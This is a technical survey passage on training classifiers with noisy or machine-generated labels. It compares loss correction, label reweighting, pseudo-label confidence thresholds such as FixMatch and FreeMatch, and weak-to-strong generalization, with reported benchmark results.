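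*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) cites a proof that when label errors depend on the input but not on the true answer, the best possible classifier is the same for noisy and clean labels. In principle, a flexible network with enough data would therefore need no correction. Patrini and colleagues acknowledge this about high-capacity networks, but expect correction to help because real training sets are finite.

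### Estimating the matrix

The most direct way to estimate T is to check a random sample of labels. With 100 checked labels from the running example, the estimated noise rate is typically off by about 4 percentage points. If the estimate is 24%, the correction makes the signal 15% too large, and if it is 16%, the signal is 12% too small. Overestimating the rate distorts the signal more than underestimating it by the same amount, because the correction divides by a number that approaches 0 as the rate approaches 50%.

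Patrini and colleagues show how to estimate T without any clean labels, using anchor points. An anchor point is an input that certainly belongs to one class, such as a photograph that can only be of a dog. Since its true class is known, any variation in its label must come from noise. The developer first trains a network on the noisy labels, without correction, to predict the probability of each noisy label. The network's prediction for the dog photograph is then the estimate of T's row for dogs. After estimating the row for each class this way, the developer trains again with the corrected loss. The method assumes that every class has an anchor point and that the first network predicts noisy labels accurately.

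Estimating noise from anchor points relies on every input in a class having the same error rate. When error rates vary within a class, anchor points give the rate for the clearest inputs. In the running example, they would probably come from the easy half, and the estimated noise rate would be 5% instead of 20%. The correction would then be exact for easy inputs but leave the hard ones with a third of the signal they should have. Choosing anchor points from the network's most confident predictions would tend to make this worse, because the network predicts noisy labels most confidently where the noise is lowest.

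Several annotators or AI judges can replace anchor points. Hanada and Futami show that two judges are enough if the inputs fall into two groups with different shares of true positives. In each group, the developer counts how often the first judge answers "yes", how often the second does, and how often both do. These six counts determine six unknowns, which are the two error rates of each judge and the share of positives in each group. In their semi-synthetic tests, a calibration estimate corrected this way closely followed the estimate from clean labels. Adjusting a model's probabilities to fit uncorrected labels could make calibration worse.

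The method assumes that the two judges' errors are independent of each other once the true answer is known, and that they don't depend on how clear-cut the input is. The same inputs may well be difficult for different AI judges. Two teachers with the error rates in the running example, making independent errors within each half, would agree on 72.5% of the labels. A developer who assumed one error rate for all inputs would infer a rate of 16.5% from that agreement, again below the true 20%.

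### When the matrix is wrong

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses*, tested what happens when T is inaccurate. They added random positive amounts to every entry of the true T, rescaled the columns to sum to 1, and used the result to train image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Accuracy under importance reweighting, which uses T to compute a weight for each label, fell as the error in T grew.

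The added amounts were all positive, so the altered matrices overstated the noise. At the largest setting, a ten-class matrix with a true noise rate of 20% would typically imply a rate of about 58%. The experiment therefore doesn't test underestimates, which are the more likely result of using anchor points when some inputs are harder than others.

Their remedy, VRNL, subtracts α times the variance of the losses from the average loss, so training favours widely spread losses. This multiplies each label's gradient by 1 + 2α·(average loss − this label's loss). With α = 0.1 and an average loss of 1, a label with a loss of 3 gets a weight of 0.6 and a label with a loss of 0.2 gets 1.16. This variance is the spread of losses across examples, not the sampling error that good weights are meant to reduce. Under reweighting, adding VRNL made accuracy fall much more slowly as the matrix got worse.

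VRNL also helped when Lin and colleagues estimated the matrix in the usual way, but the gains varied widely. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, it raised the accuracy of forward correction from 44.5% to 54.1% when half the labels were flipped at random. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one other class, accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 42.3%, although they also used a smaller α in that test. On Clothing1M, a million shopping photographs labelled from sellers' text, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.4%.

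### Judging labels by their loss

VRNL relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorize exceptions later, so early in training a wrong label often has a higher loss than a right one. Small-loss selection uses this difference directly by training only on the labels with the lowest losses. In Co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks each choose low-loss labels for the other to train on.

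Co-teaching needs the noise rate to decide what share of the labels to keep. In *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, Patel and Sastry (2021) gave Co-teaching and two similar methods a rate of 50% when the true rate was 70%, and all three became less accurate. This is because when only 30% of the labels are right, a method that keeps half of them will have at least 40% wrong labels among those it keeps, even if it ranks them perfectly.

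Patel and Sastry's method, BARE, gets its cut-off from each batch and needs neither a noise rate nor clean labels. For each class in the batch, the code computes the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities that the network gives to the labels of that class. It keeps labels whose probability is at least one standard deviation above the mean. The cut-off therefore moves as the network becomes more confident. On Clothing1M, BARE reached 72.3%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. The best competitor, DivideMix, reached 74.8% with about 2.4 times the computing time.

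The published rule, however, seems inconsistent with a reported result. By Cantelli's inequality, at most half of a set of numbers can lie one standard deviation or more above their mean, unless all the numbers are equal. Yet Patel and Sastry report that BARE kept about 80% of the labels in one CIFAR-10 experiment. The code may therefore differ from the formula, so developers who use the method should check how many labels it keeps.

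Meta-Weight-Net, by Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, learns the relationship between loss and weight from a trusted set. A very small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, takes a label's loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Each training step has three parts:

1. The code makes a trial update of the main model, using the current weights.
2. It measures the loss of the updated model on trusted examples and adjusts the small network to reduce that loss.
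3. It goes back and makes the real update with the new weights.

A label's weight tends to rise if training on it moves the model in the same direction as training on trusted examples would. But the small network that sets the weights takes only the loss as input, so a wrong label and a difficult but correct one get the same weight if their losses are equal. An implementation can also divide the weights by their sum in each batch, as Mai and colleagues do in their method for regression.

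| Method | Setting shared by all labels | What it computes for each label | Clean labels | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | T | Noisy version of the prediction | Optional, for estimating T | Needed |
| Co-teaching | Share to keep | Rank by loss | Not needed | Needed |
| BARE | Number of standard deviations | Keep or drop, relative to its class in the batch | Not needed | Not needed |
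| Meta-Weight-Net | Learned curve from loss to weight | Weight | 1,000 in the CIFAR tests | Not needed |
| VRNL | α | Weight from the loss | Not needed | Needed only for the correction it is added to |

Shu and colleagues compared Meta-Weight-Net with GLC, a loss correction that uses trusted data. This is one of the more direct tests of judging labels separately versus correcting them with one matrix. The trusted set had 1,000 clean images. Wrong labels could be any class under uniform noise, but under flip noise they were limited to classes chosen as similar to the true one.

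| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | GLC (one matrix) | Meta-Weight-Net (separate weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 40% | 68.1% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform, 40% | 51.1% | 61.3% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, flip, 20% | 76.8% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, flip, 40% | 70.8% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100, flip, 40% | 43.0% | 62.2% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform setting, no noise | 80.0% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

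Separate weights did better under uniform noise, and the matrix did better when 40% of the labels were flipped. This is plausible because a matrix can exactly describe a consistent confusion between two classes, while a network that learns the confusion will soon give the wrong labels a low loss. The last row shows that correcting labels that are already right can do harm. GLC lost 6 points on clean CIFAR-100 labels, perhaps because 1,000 trusted images give only about ten per class for estimating 9,900 error rates.

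The learned weights also slow training. In Patel and Sastry's timings on CIFAR-10, BARE took 13% longer than ordinary training, and Meta-Weight-Net took more than nine times as long as BARE.

### Separate weights from a single matrix

A global matrix can also supply the per-example weights. Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Dirichlet-Based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning*, start from importance reweighting, which gives each label the weight

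w = (predicted probability that the label is the true class) / (predicted probability of seeing that label)

The numerator is p, the student's predicted probability for the given label, and T converts it into the denominator. With 20% error rates and two classes, the weight is p/(0.2 + 0.6p), which is 1.22 when p is 0.9 and 0.38 when p is 0.1. The weights are exact if T and the student's predictions are both correct. In practice, the student is still learning to predict correctly, so the weights are approximate.

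These weights match the implicit weights in forward correction, apart from a constant factor of 0.6. So when noise is uniform and the weights stay fixed during each update, the two methods push the student in the same direction. Their results in the table below are therefore close when the student trains with the exact matrix under random noise.

Bae and colleagues' own method, RENT, uses the weights as sampling probabilities. From each batch, the code draws a new batch at random, with replacement, and weights the drawn labels equally in training. A label with a weight of 0.05 is usually left out, whereas reweighting would always include it, with a small effect. To compare the two methods, Bae and colleagues draw random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate sets of proportions that sum to 1. One parameter controls how much the weights vary around their average.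 With no variation the result is reweighting, and with the maximum variation it is resampling.

Resampling and weighting give each label the same average weight, so any advantage of resampling must come from the added randomness. Extra randomness would only harm an estimate of an average, but Bae and colleagues argue that it makes wrong labels harder for a neural network to memorize. After training with RENT, fewer of the wrong labels had a high predicted probability. Weights can also lose their effect in large networks that end up fitting every label, so leaving a label out may work better than reducing its weight.

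The table gives their accuracies, averaged over five runs. CIFAR-10N has labels from crowd workers, and the rows here use its noisiest set of labels. PDN and BLTM estimate a different matrix for each image.

| Dataset and noise | Matrix | Ordinary training | Forward | Reweighting | Resampling (RENT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | One, exact | 46.6% | 57.4% | 58.6% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | One, estimated | 46.6% | 58.8% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
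| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | One, estimated | 69.7% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors | One, estimated | 60.4% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors | Per image (PDN) | 60.4% | 57.5% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors | Per image (BLTM) | 60.4% | 65.8% | 43.5% | 69.7% |
| Clothing1M | One, estimated | 66.9% | 67.1% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Clothing1M | Per image (BLTM) | 66.9% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 70.0% |

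Resampling beat reweighting in 46 of 48 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, and beat forward correction in 42. On human errors, how the student used the matrix mattered more than whether each image had its own. With forward correction, replacing the single matrix with BLTM's per-image matrices gained 1.3 points on CIFAR-10N and 0.1 on Clothing1M, while using PDN's per-image matrices lost 7 points on CIFAR-10N. Keeping the single matrix and switching from forward correction to resampling gained 3.5 points on CIFAR-10N and 1.1 on Clothing1M. The 43.5% for reweighting with BLTM is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 28 points.

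On CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise, forward correction reached 71.8% accuracy with a matrix estimated by Dual T, but only 57.4% with the true matrix. This result doesn't fit Patrini and colleagues' view that estimating the matrix is the bottleneck. One possible explanation is that a network prone to memorizing labels needs something other than the correct rate.

Training details also affect results. Lin and colleagues report 77.6% for forward correction on CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise, 19 points more than Bae and colleagues report with the same kind of estimated matrix. Results can therefore differ more between papers than between methods, so only comparisons within one paper are informative.

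### From random flips to errors made by models

The comparisons of training methods above date from 2016 to 2024. Their labels contain artificial errors, human errors or mistakes from sellers' text, and none were written by a language model. A developer who relies on these comparisons for machine-generated labels has to assume that the results apply to a different kind of error.

The assumption is weakest for small-loss selection. In *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?*, Shin, Ha and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong and compared the losses of right and wrong labels. When the errors were random, most wrong labels had a clearly higher loss. When the errors swapped labels between pairs of classes, the two sets of losses looked alike, and Co-teaching improved accuracy only from 45.3% to 47.3%. Shin and colleagues' own method, FOCI,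 which favours low-loss labels whose predicted probability has varied during training, reached 59.5%.

They also tested noise that was closer to machine errors, using error rates from a pretrained network's confusion matrix. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, ordinary training reached 45.8% accuracy, Co-teaching 55.9% and FOCI 57.9%. Small-loss selection was much more useful here than under pair swaps, probably because a real network spreads its mistakes over several similar classes. This is mildly encouraging, but the errors still depended only on the class. A real model tends to err on particular images, such as a dog that looks like a cat, and a student can learn that pattern as easily as the teacher did.

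When errors depend on both the input and the true answer, no method can correct them from the noisy labels alone. Suppose that on one topic the teacher prefers A in 40% of the comparisons. If the teacher is always right, A is better 40% of the time. If it misses half of A's wins and makes no other mistakes, A is better 80% of the time. The labels look the same in both cases, but the right prediction is B in the first and A in the second. Im and Grigas prove that, in the worst case, an error proportional to the average noise rate remains however many labels there are, even if anchor points exist. They also show that ordinary training achieves the best worst-case guarantee, up to a constant factor. A correction or weighting rule can therefore reliably improve on ordinary training only by using clean labels or making assumptions about the errors.

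Worst cases are not typical, and the running example is much milder because its errors don't depend on the true answer. But AI judges do have harmful biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A global noise rate can't remove such a bias if it affects only some inputs, and the loss won't reveal it once the student has learned the same preference.

The limit is clearest when a model trains on its own predictions. The loss on a hard pseudo-label is then the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in it, so choosing the labels with the lowest loss selects the most confident ones. A wrong pseudo-label starts out agreeing with the model, so the disagreement that exposes randomly flipped labels is missing unless it comes from a second network, an earlier version of the model or an altered copy of the input.

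## How should a model choose which of its own predictions to train on?

Most methods train a model on the predictions it is most confident about. They differ in the confidence threshold they set and in whether it stays fixed, changes during training or varies between classes. When trusted labels are very scarce, an adaptive threshold often gives much lower error than a fixed one. The adaptive methods rank differently across benchmarks, and a clear lead in one codebase can disappear in another.

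### Confirmation bias

In self-training, a model learns from a few trusted labels, predicts labels for unlabelled inputs, and then trains on those predictions, so its mistakes become training targets. Suppose an image classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.55 for a photo of a dog. The hard pseudo-label is "cat", so the next training step raises that probability, and the model repeats the mistake with more confidence. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls this confirmation bias and defines it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels.

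If a soft label equals the model's current prediction for the same image, the gradient of the cross-entropy is zero and the model learns nothing. Self-training therefore needs the label to differ from the prediction. This difference can come from using an older prediction as the label or from distorting the image.

Arazo and colleagues trained on older predictions, updating each soft label after every pass through the data. With 4,000 trusted labels, the error was 11.4% on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% on CIFAR-100. Adding mixup lowered these figures to 7.2% and 41.8%. With only 500 trusted labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 32.1% even with mixup.

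When trusted labels are scarce, pseudo-labels can dominate each batch. With 500 trusted images and batches of 100, an average batch contains about one trusted image, so the pseudo-labels have 99% of the weight. Arazo and colleagues therefore set a minimum number of trusted images per batch. A larger global weight on the trusted loss would also change the balance, but they preferred to update on trusted images more often rather than make each update larger.

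*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and found more bias with fewer trusted labels. Better pseudo-labels at the start improved the final model, which suggests that much of the damage happens early.

### One fixed cut-off

FixMatch keeps only labels with a confidence of at least τ, usually 0.95, and trains on heavily distorted copies of the images. The heavy distortion is essential. When Sohn and colleagues used lightly altered copies instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

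Sohn and colleagues also varied the confidence cut-off, using one set of 250 trusted labels. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.95 reduced the share of kept labels that were wrong from 6.4% to 3.5%, and the test error from 6.4% to 4.8%. At 0.99, only 2.1% of the kept labels were wrong, but the test error rose slightly to 5.1%. By the end of training, 98% of the images passed the 0.95 cut-off. A fixed cut-off therefore mainly determines how early each image enters training. This may be why they didn't need to raise the global weight λᵤ gradually, as earlier methods did.

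The choice of cut-off matters more when there are fewer trusted labels. *FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 trusted labels, four per class. The error was 7.5% with a cut-off of 0.95 and 15.6% with 0.75.

### Cut-offs that adapt

*Dash* (2021) replaces the fixed cut-off with a global one that tightens during training, on a schedule that the developer chooses in advance. At training step t, it keeps an image if its loss is at most a limit ρₜ. If the loss and the label come from the same copy of the image, this is the same as requiring a confidence of at least exp(−ρₜ). A limit of 0.29 corresponds to a confidence of 0.75, and a limit of 0.05 to 0.95.

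*FlexMatch* (2021) introduced a separate cut-off for each class. For each class c, it counts the images that the model assigns to c with a confidence of at least τ. *Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) gives the count as

α(c) = Σ 1(max q ≥ τ) · 1(argmax q = c)

where q is the model's prediction for an image and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method divides each count by the largest one to get β(c), and sets the cut-off for the class to M(β(c))·τ, where M is an increasing function. If M left the ratio unchanged, a class with half as many confident predictions as the leading class would have a cut-off of 0.475 instead of 0.95.

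*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) notes that lowering the confidence cut-off for classes with few confident predictions assumes that all classes are equally common and that these classes are hard to learn. If a class is simply rare, this rule still lowers its cut-off and lets more incorrect labels into training.

Wang and colleagues propose FreeMatch, which adapts both the global cut-off and the class cut-offs. They motivate it with two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves of different widths. Confidence is a logistic function of the input, and its steepness β grows as the model learns. Suppose the means are 2 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. With β = 2, their formula implies that a cut-off of 0.95 keeps 25% of the inputs, and 64% of those get the label of the wider class. With β = 6, it keeps 80%, and 57% of those get the label of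 the narrower class. The same cut-off therefore has very different effects at different stages of training, and it produces unbalanced labels from balanced data.

FreeMatch sets its global cut-off to a running average of the model's confidence:

τₜ = m·τₜ₋₁ + (1 − m)·(average confidence in the current batch)

The overall cut-off, τₜ, is a running average that starts at 1 divided by the number of classes. With a decay factor of m = 0.999, it mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. The method also keeps a running average, p̃ₜ(c), of the probability the model gives to each class c. The cut-off for class c is τₜ·p̃ₜ(c)/max p̃ₜ, so classes the model predicts less often have lower cut-offs. A separate penalty encourages the model to spread its predictions over the classes.

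### Smooth weights

A cut-off treats confidences of 0.94 and 0.10 alike if it excludes both. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *SoftMatch*, replace it with a weight that falls gradually:

w = exp(−(confidence − μₜ)² / (2σₜ²)) if the confidence is below μₜ, and w = 1 otherwise

The curve's centre μₜ and variance σₜ² are running averages of the mean and variance of confidence in each batch. All images share this curve, but each gets its own weight. SoftMatch also has a class adjustment called uniform alignment. It divides each class's predicted probability by the average for that class, rescales the results to sum to 1, and uses them to compute the weight. The label still comes from the original prediction.

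### Five predictions under three rules

Suppose a batch contains five images, which the model labels "cat" or "dog" with confidences of 0.99, 0.96, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55. The mean is 0.83 and the variance is 0.033. Assume the running averages have settled at these values, and the model's average probability for "dog" is 80% of its average for "cat". FreeMatch's cut-off is then 0.83 for cats and 0.66 for dogs. In practice, SoftMatch divides the variance by 4, which makes the curve narrower. The SoftMatch column leaves out uniform alignment.

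| Label and confidence | FixMatch | FreeMatch, global cut-off only | FreeMatch, full cut-off | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Cat, 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average weight | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Expected share correct, by weight | 97.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
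| Equivalent number of perfect labels | 1.81 | 2.43 | 2.56 | 2.67 |

The last two rows assume that confidence is calibrated. The final row also assumes independent errors and uses the variance formula for estimating an average from binary labels. By that formula, equal weights would make the batch worth 2.18 perfect labels, and the best weights, proportional to 2p − 1, would make it worth 2.71. SoftMatch comes close to the best weights here, while FixMatch does worse than equal weights.

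Confirmation bias undermines both assumptions, because a self-training model becomes overconfident and repeats related mistakes. If the example labeled "dog" with 0.96 confidence is really a cat, all three rules give the wrong label full weight.

### Quantity and quality

Chen and colleagues describe the choice of weights as a trade-off between quantity and quality. Quantity is the average weight on the unlabelled data. Quality is the share of the total weight given to correct labels, which is 1 minus the effective noise rate. The table gives both. In a toy problem with four trusted labels, FixMatch excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels, while about 16% of the labels that FlexMatch used were wrong.

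The trade-off between quantity and quality is roughly one between variance and bias. Low quantity raises variance because there are fewer labels to average over. Low quality usually increases bias because the model's errors are systematic and don't cancel out. However, dropping labels can also cause bias if the model is rarely confident about a certain class or kind of image. Quantity is also an imperfect guide to variance, since doubling every weight doubles the quantity but adds no information and leaves the effective number of labels unchanged.

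Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee that SoftMatch's quantity is at least half the maximum, assuming that half the confidences lie above their mean. That assumption holds for a symmetric distribution, but early in training a few confident predictions can pull the mean above most of the others.

### Error rates on the same benchmarks

The table compares the five methods in one codebase. It gives the average test error, in percent, over three random seeds, and the spread between runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. STL-10 has ten classes, and its unlabelled images include objects outside those classes.

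| Benchmark (trusted labels) | FixMatch | Dash | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (40) | 7.47 ± 0.28 | 8.93 ± 3.11 | 4.97 ± 0.06 | 4.90 ± 0.04 | 4.91 ± 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (250) | 4.86 ± 0.05 | 5.16 ± 0.23 | 4.98 ± 0.09 | 4.88 ± 0.18 | 4.82 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 (400) | 46.42 ± 0.82 | 44.82 ± 0.96 | 39.94 ± 1.62 | 37.98 ± 0.42 | 37.10 ± 0.77 |
| SVHN (40) | 3.81 ± 1.18 | 2.19 ± 0.18 | 8.19 ± 3.20 | 1.97 ± 0.02 | 2.33 ± 0.25 |
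| SVHN (1,000) | 1.96 ± 0.03 | 1.97 ± 0.01 | 6.72 ± 0.30 | 1.96 ± 0.03 | 2.01 ± 0.01 |
| STL-10 (40) | 35.97 ± 4.14 | 34.52 ± 4.30 | 29.15 ± 4.16 | 15.56 ± 0.55 | 21.42 ± 3.48 |

In this comparison, one method beats another only if the gap between them is larger than their two spreads added together. With only three seeds, this test is a rough guide. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch all beat FixMatch, but none of the three beats another. With 250 labels, no method beats FixMatch, and FixMatch beats Dash, but only just. On CIFAR-100, FlexMatch, FreeMatch and SoftMatch again beat FixMatch, and SoftMatch also beats FlexMatch. FreeMatch beats every other method on STL-10 and on SVHN with 40 labels, although it only just beats Dash on SVHN. Dash beats FixMatch only on SVHN with 40 labels.

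FlexMatch did much worse than FixMatch on SVHN with 1,000 labels, by far more than the spread in results. Chen and colleagues attribute this to too many wrong pseudo-labels at the start of training. The dataset's uneven classes also violate one of the method's assumptions. FreeMatch had difficulty on SVHN too, because its low early cut-off stopped the model from grouping the images properly. Wang and colleagues therefore trained on trusted labels alone for two epochs and restricted the cut-off to between 0.90 and 0.95, so FreeMatch's good result on SVHN comes from a cut-off that hardly moves.

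Differences between implementations can be larger than differences between methods. For CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, Sohn and colleagues originally reported a FixMatch error of 11.4% or 13.8%, depending on the type of distortion, compared with 7.5% in the table. With one fixed set of 40 labels, the error ranged from 5.5% to 13.3% when only the random seed changed. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2025) re-ran the methods in a newer codebase for *CGMatch*. FreeMatch lost its lead on STL-10 with 40 labels in these runs, with an error of 26.6 ± 3.2%, up from 15.6%, compared with 22.4 ± 5.4% for SoftMatch.

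The results on text are similar. Chen and colleagues trained the language model BERT to sort news articles by topic, using 40 trusted labels. The error was 12.7 ± 0.2% with SoftMatch, 15.5 ± 2.0% with FlexMatch and 17.1 ± 3.1% with FixMatch. On Amazon reviews with 1,000 labels, all three methods had errors between 42.1% and 42.7%, and the differences were smaller than the spread.

### Does the level make the difference?

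The advantage of an adaptive cut-off over a fixed cut-off of 0.95 must depend on which machine-generated labels it admits and when, not just how many. An adaptive cut-off usually admits more labels, but so does lowering FixMatch's fixed cut-off, which roughly doubled the error with 40 trusted labels.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of FreeMatch's cut-off separately on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, leaving out the penalty that spreads predictions over classes:

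| Cut-off | Error |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | 7.47 ± 0.28% |
| Global running average | 6.06 ± 0.65% |
| 0.95, adjusted for each class | 5.13 ± 0.03% |
| Global running average, adjusted for each class | 4.92 ± 0.04% |

Changing the cut-off over time and adjusting it for each class both reduced the error by more than the spread in the results. How each class's progress is measured also matters, since combining the global running average with FlexMatch's class adjustment gave an error of 8.40 ± 2.49%, no better than a fixed cut-off.

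Later evidence favours the global approach. Cheng and colleagues compared a global running average with FreeMatch's class cut-offs in their own method, changing nothing else. The global version had the lower average error in all 12 settings, though the gap exceeded the spread in only four, three of them on SVHN. They attribute this to class cut-offs needing many predictions per class to be accurate. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues gave each class its own curve in SoftMatch, the error on CIFAR-10 was about the same with 250 labels but significantly higher with 40.

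When some classes have far more examples than others, correcting the imbalance directly can reduce error more than changing the confidence cut-off. Wang and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 150 times as many images as the rarest. The error was 31.2% with FixMatch and 28.8% with FreeMatch. Adding a separate class-balancing method reduced both to 22.3%.

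Weighting each image separately doesn't always help either. When Chen and colleagues used the confidence itself as the weight, the error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels was 11.4 ± 3.9%, compared with 4.9 ± 0.1% for SoftMatch's curve and 7.5 ± 0.3% for FixMatch's cut-off. As in the earlier averaging example, such weights give unreliable labels too much influence. The exact width of SoftMatch's curve seems to matter less. Using the full variance instead of a quarter of it would raise the lowest weight in the worked batch from 0.01 to 0.31, but in a test on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, the same change raised the error only from 4.8% to 5.0%.

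### Signals other than maximum confidence

All five methods rank predictions by the highest class probability, or by a loss closely related to it. Two recent methods add another signal. Cheng and colleagues argue that confidence alone is a poor guide when trusted labels are scarce, especially early in training. Their method, CGMatch, also counts how often the model has predicted each class for an image. It then computes the Count-Gap, which is the count for the most frequent class minus the count for the second most frequent. If the model has labelled an image "cat" 70 times, "dog" 20 times and "fish" 10 times, the gap is 50.

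CGMatch trains normally on images whose confidence is at or above a global running average. It also uses images below that average if they have a large Count-Gap, but with a loss of (1 − p⁰·⁷)/0.7, where p is the probability of the pseudo-label. This loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p⁰·⁷, which is 0.93 when p is 0.9 and 0.20 when p is 0.1. The method discards images that fail both tests.

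CGMatch had the lowest average error in 8 of 12 settings, but its lead over the runner-up exceeded the spread in only one, SVHN with four labels per class, where its error was 2.4 ± 0.1% against 2.8 ± 0.2%. On STL-10 with 25 labels per class, it was clearly worse than SoftMatch, at 9.5% against 8.0%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Count-Gap works poorly on images from classes missing from the trusted labels.

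CGMatch differs from earlier methods in its signal, its loss and the amount of data it uses, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of the Count-Gap. A better comparison is between FreeMatch and the version of CGMatch that uses FreeMatch's class cut-offs. That version had lower average error than FreeMatch in six settings and higher in six others. The comparison isn't exact, because FreeMatch also has a class-balancing penalty, but it gives little reason to credit the Count-Gap for CGMatch's advantage. The switch to a global cut-off may explain more of it.

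Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, look at how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose there are four classes and the highest probability is 0.70. The other three classes could have 0.10 each, or one of them could have 0.28 and the other two 0.01. A rule based on maximum confidence treats these predictions alike, but the second has a strong competitor. CoVar measures the difference with the variance v of the remaining probabilities and combines it with the confidence p in a score, where K is the number of classes and a lower score is better:

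−log p + (K − 1)²·v / (2(1 − p))

The score is 0.36 for the first prediction and 0.60 for the second. An evenly spread prediction with a confidence of 0.55 would also score 0.60. CoVar then uses the two parts of the score to divide the batch's predictions into a reliable group and an unreliable group. Predictions near or above the centre of the reliable group get the largest weights.

One of the paper's experiments separates the effect of choosing better predictions from the effect of training on more data. The model labelled every pixel in a photograph and was scored on the average overlap between predicted and true regions. A fixed confidence cut-off of 0.95 scored 77.2. Removing the predictions that passed the cut-off but that CoVar rejected raised the score to 78.9, even though the model trained on less data. Then adding the predictions that CoVar accepted below the cut-off raised it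 to 79.8. This suggests that about two-thirds of the gain came from rejecting confident predictions with a strong competing class, and the rest from using more data. The paper doesn't report how much the scores in this experiment varied, but the full method's score varied by about 0.4 between seeds.

For image classification, Liu and colleagues added CoVar to SimPLE, an existing method, and the error fell from 5.9% to 4.8 ± 0.3% on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, and from 50.6% to 47.5 ± 0.2% on CIFAR-100 with 400. CGMatch reached almost the same error rates with a different signal. The procedure for dividing the predictions also seems to matter. On CIFAR-10 with the most trusted labels, replacing CoVar's procedure with k-means, a standard clustering method, raised the error from 4.8% to 7.5%. In the same test, a fixed cut-off of 0.95 gave 8.8%, but unmodified SimPLE, which also uses thresholds,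 reached 5.1%. The test may therefore exaggerate the benefit of CoVar's procedure.

CoVar's extra signal adds nothing when there are only two possible answers. The remaining probability then belongs to a single class, so v is always 0 and the score depends on confidence alone. Any other signal computed from a single two-way prediction also depends only on confidence, because one probability determines the other. A better signal for two-way labels has to use other information, such as the model's earlier predictions, as the Count-Gap does, or another model's output.

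## How much should a strong model trust labels from a weaker one?

A strong student usually becomes better than its weak teacher even when it trains on all the teacher's labels equally. Giving some labels more weight than others can improve it further, but only if the developer can reliably tell which labels are right. Using the teacher's confidence to judge this often helps little. In recent tests, a separate network trained on checked answers did much better, but training it requires true labels from a similar task.

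### Weak-to-strong training and recovery

In the standard experiment, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small pretrained model trains on half of a dataset with true labels and becomes the teacher. It then labels the other half, and a much larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trains on true labels, to show what the student could have achieved. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

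recovery = (student − teacher) / (larger model with true labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the larger model trained on true labels 80%, recovery is 50%. Recovery is 0% if the student only matches its teacher, and negative if it does worse.

OpenAI researchers designed the experiment and ran it on models from the GPT-4 family. With a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half the gap on 22 text-classification tasks. Recovery was usually only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot response people preferred. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers.

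These gains depend on the student copying its teacher imperfectly, since a perfect copy would recover nothing. On the text tasks, larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, probably because pretraining had already taught them most of what the task requires, while the teacher's particular mistakes are harder to learn. The advantage can fade as training continues. Stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised recovery on the text tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but a developer without true labels can't identify that point.

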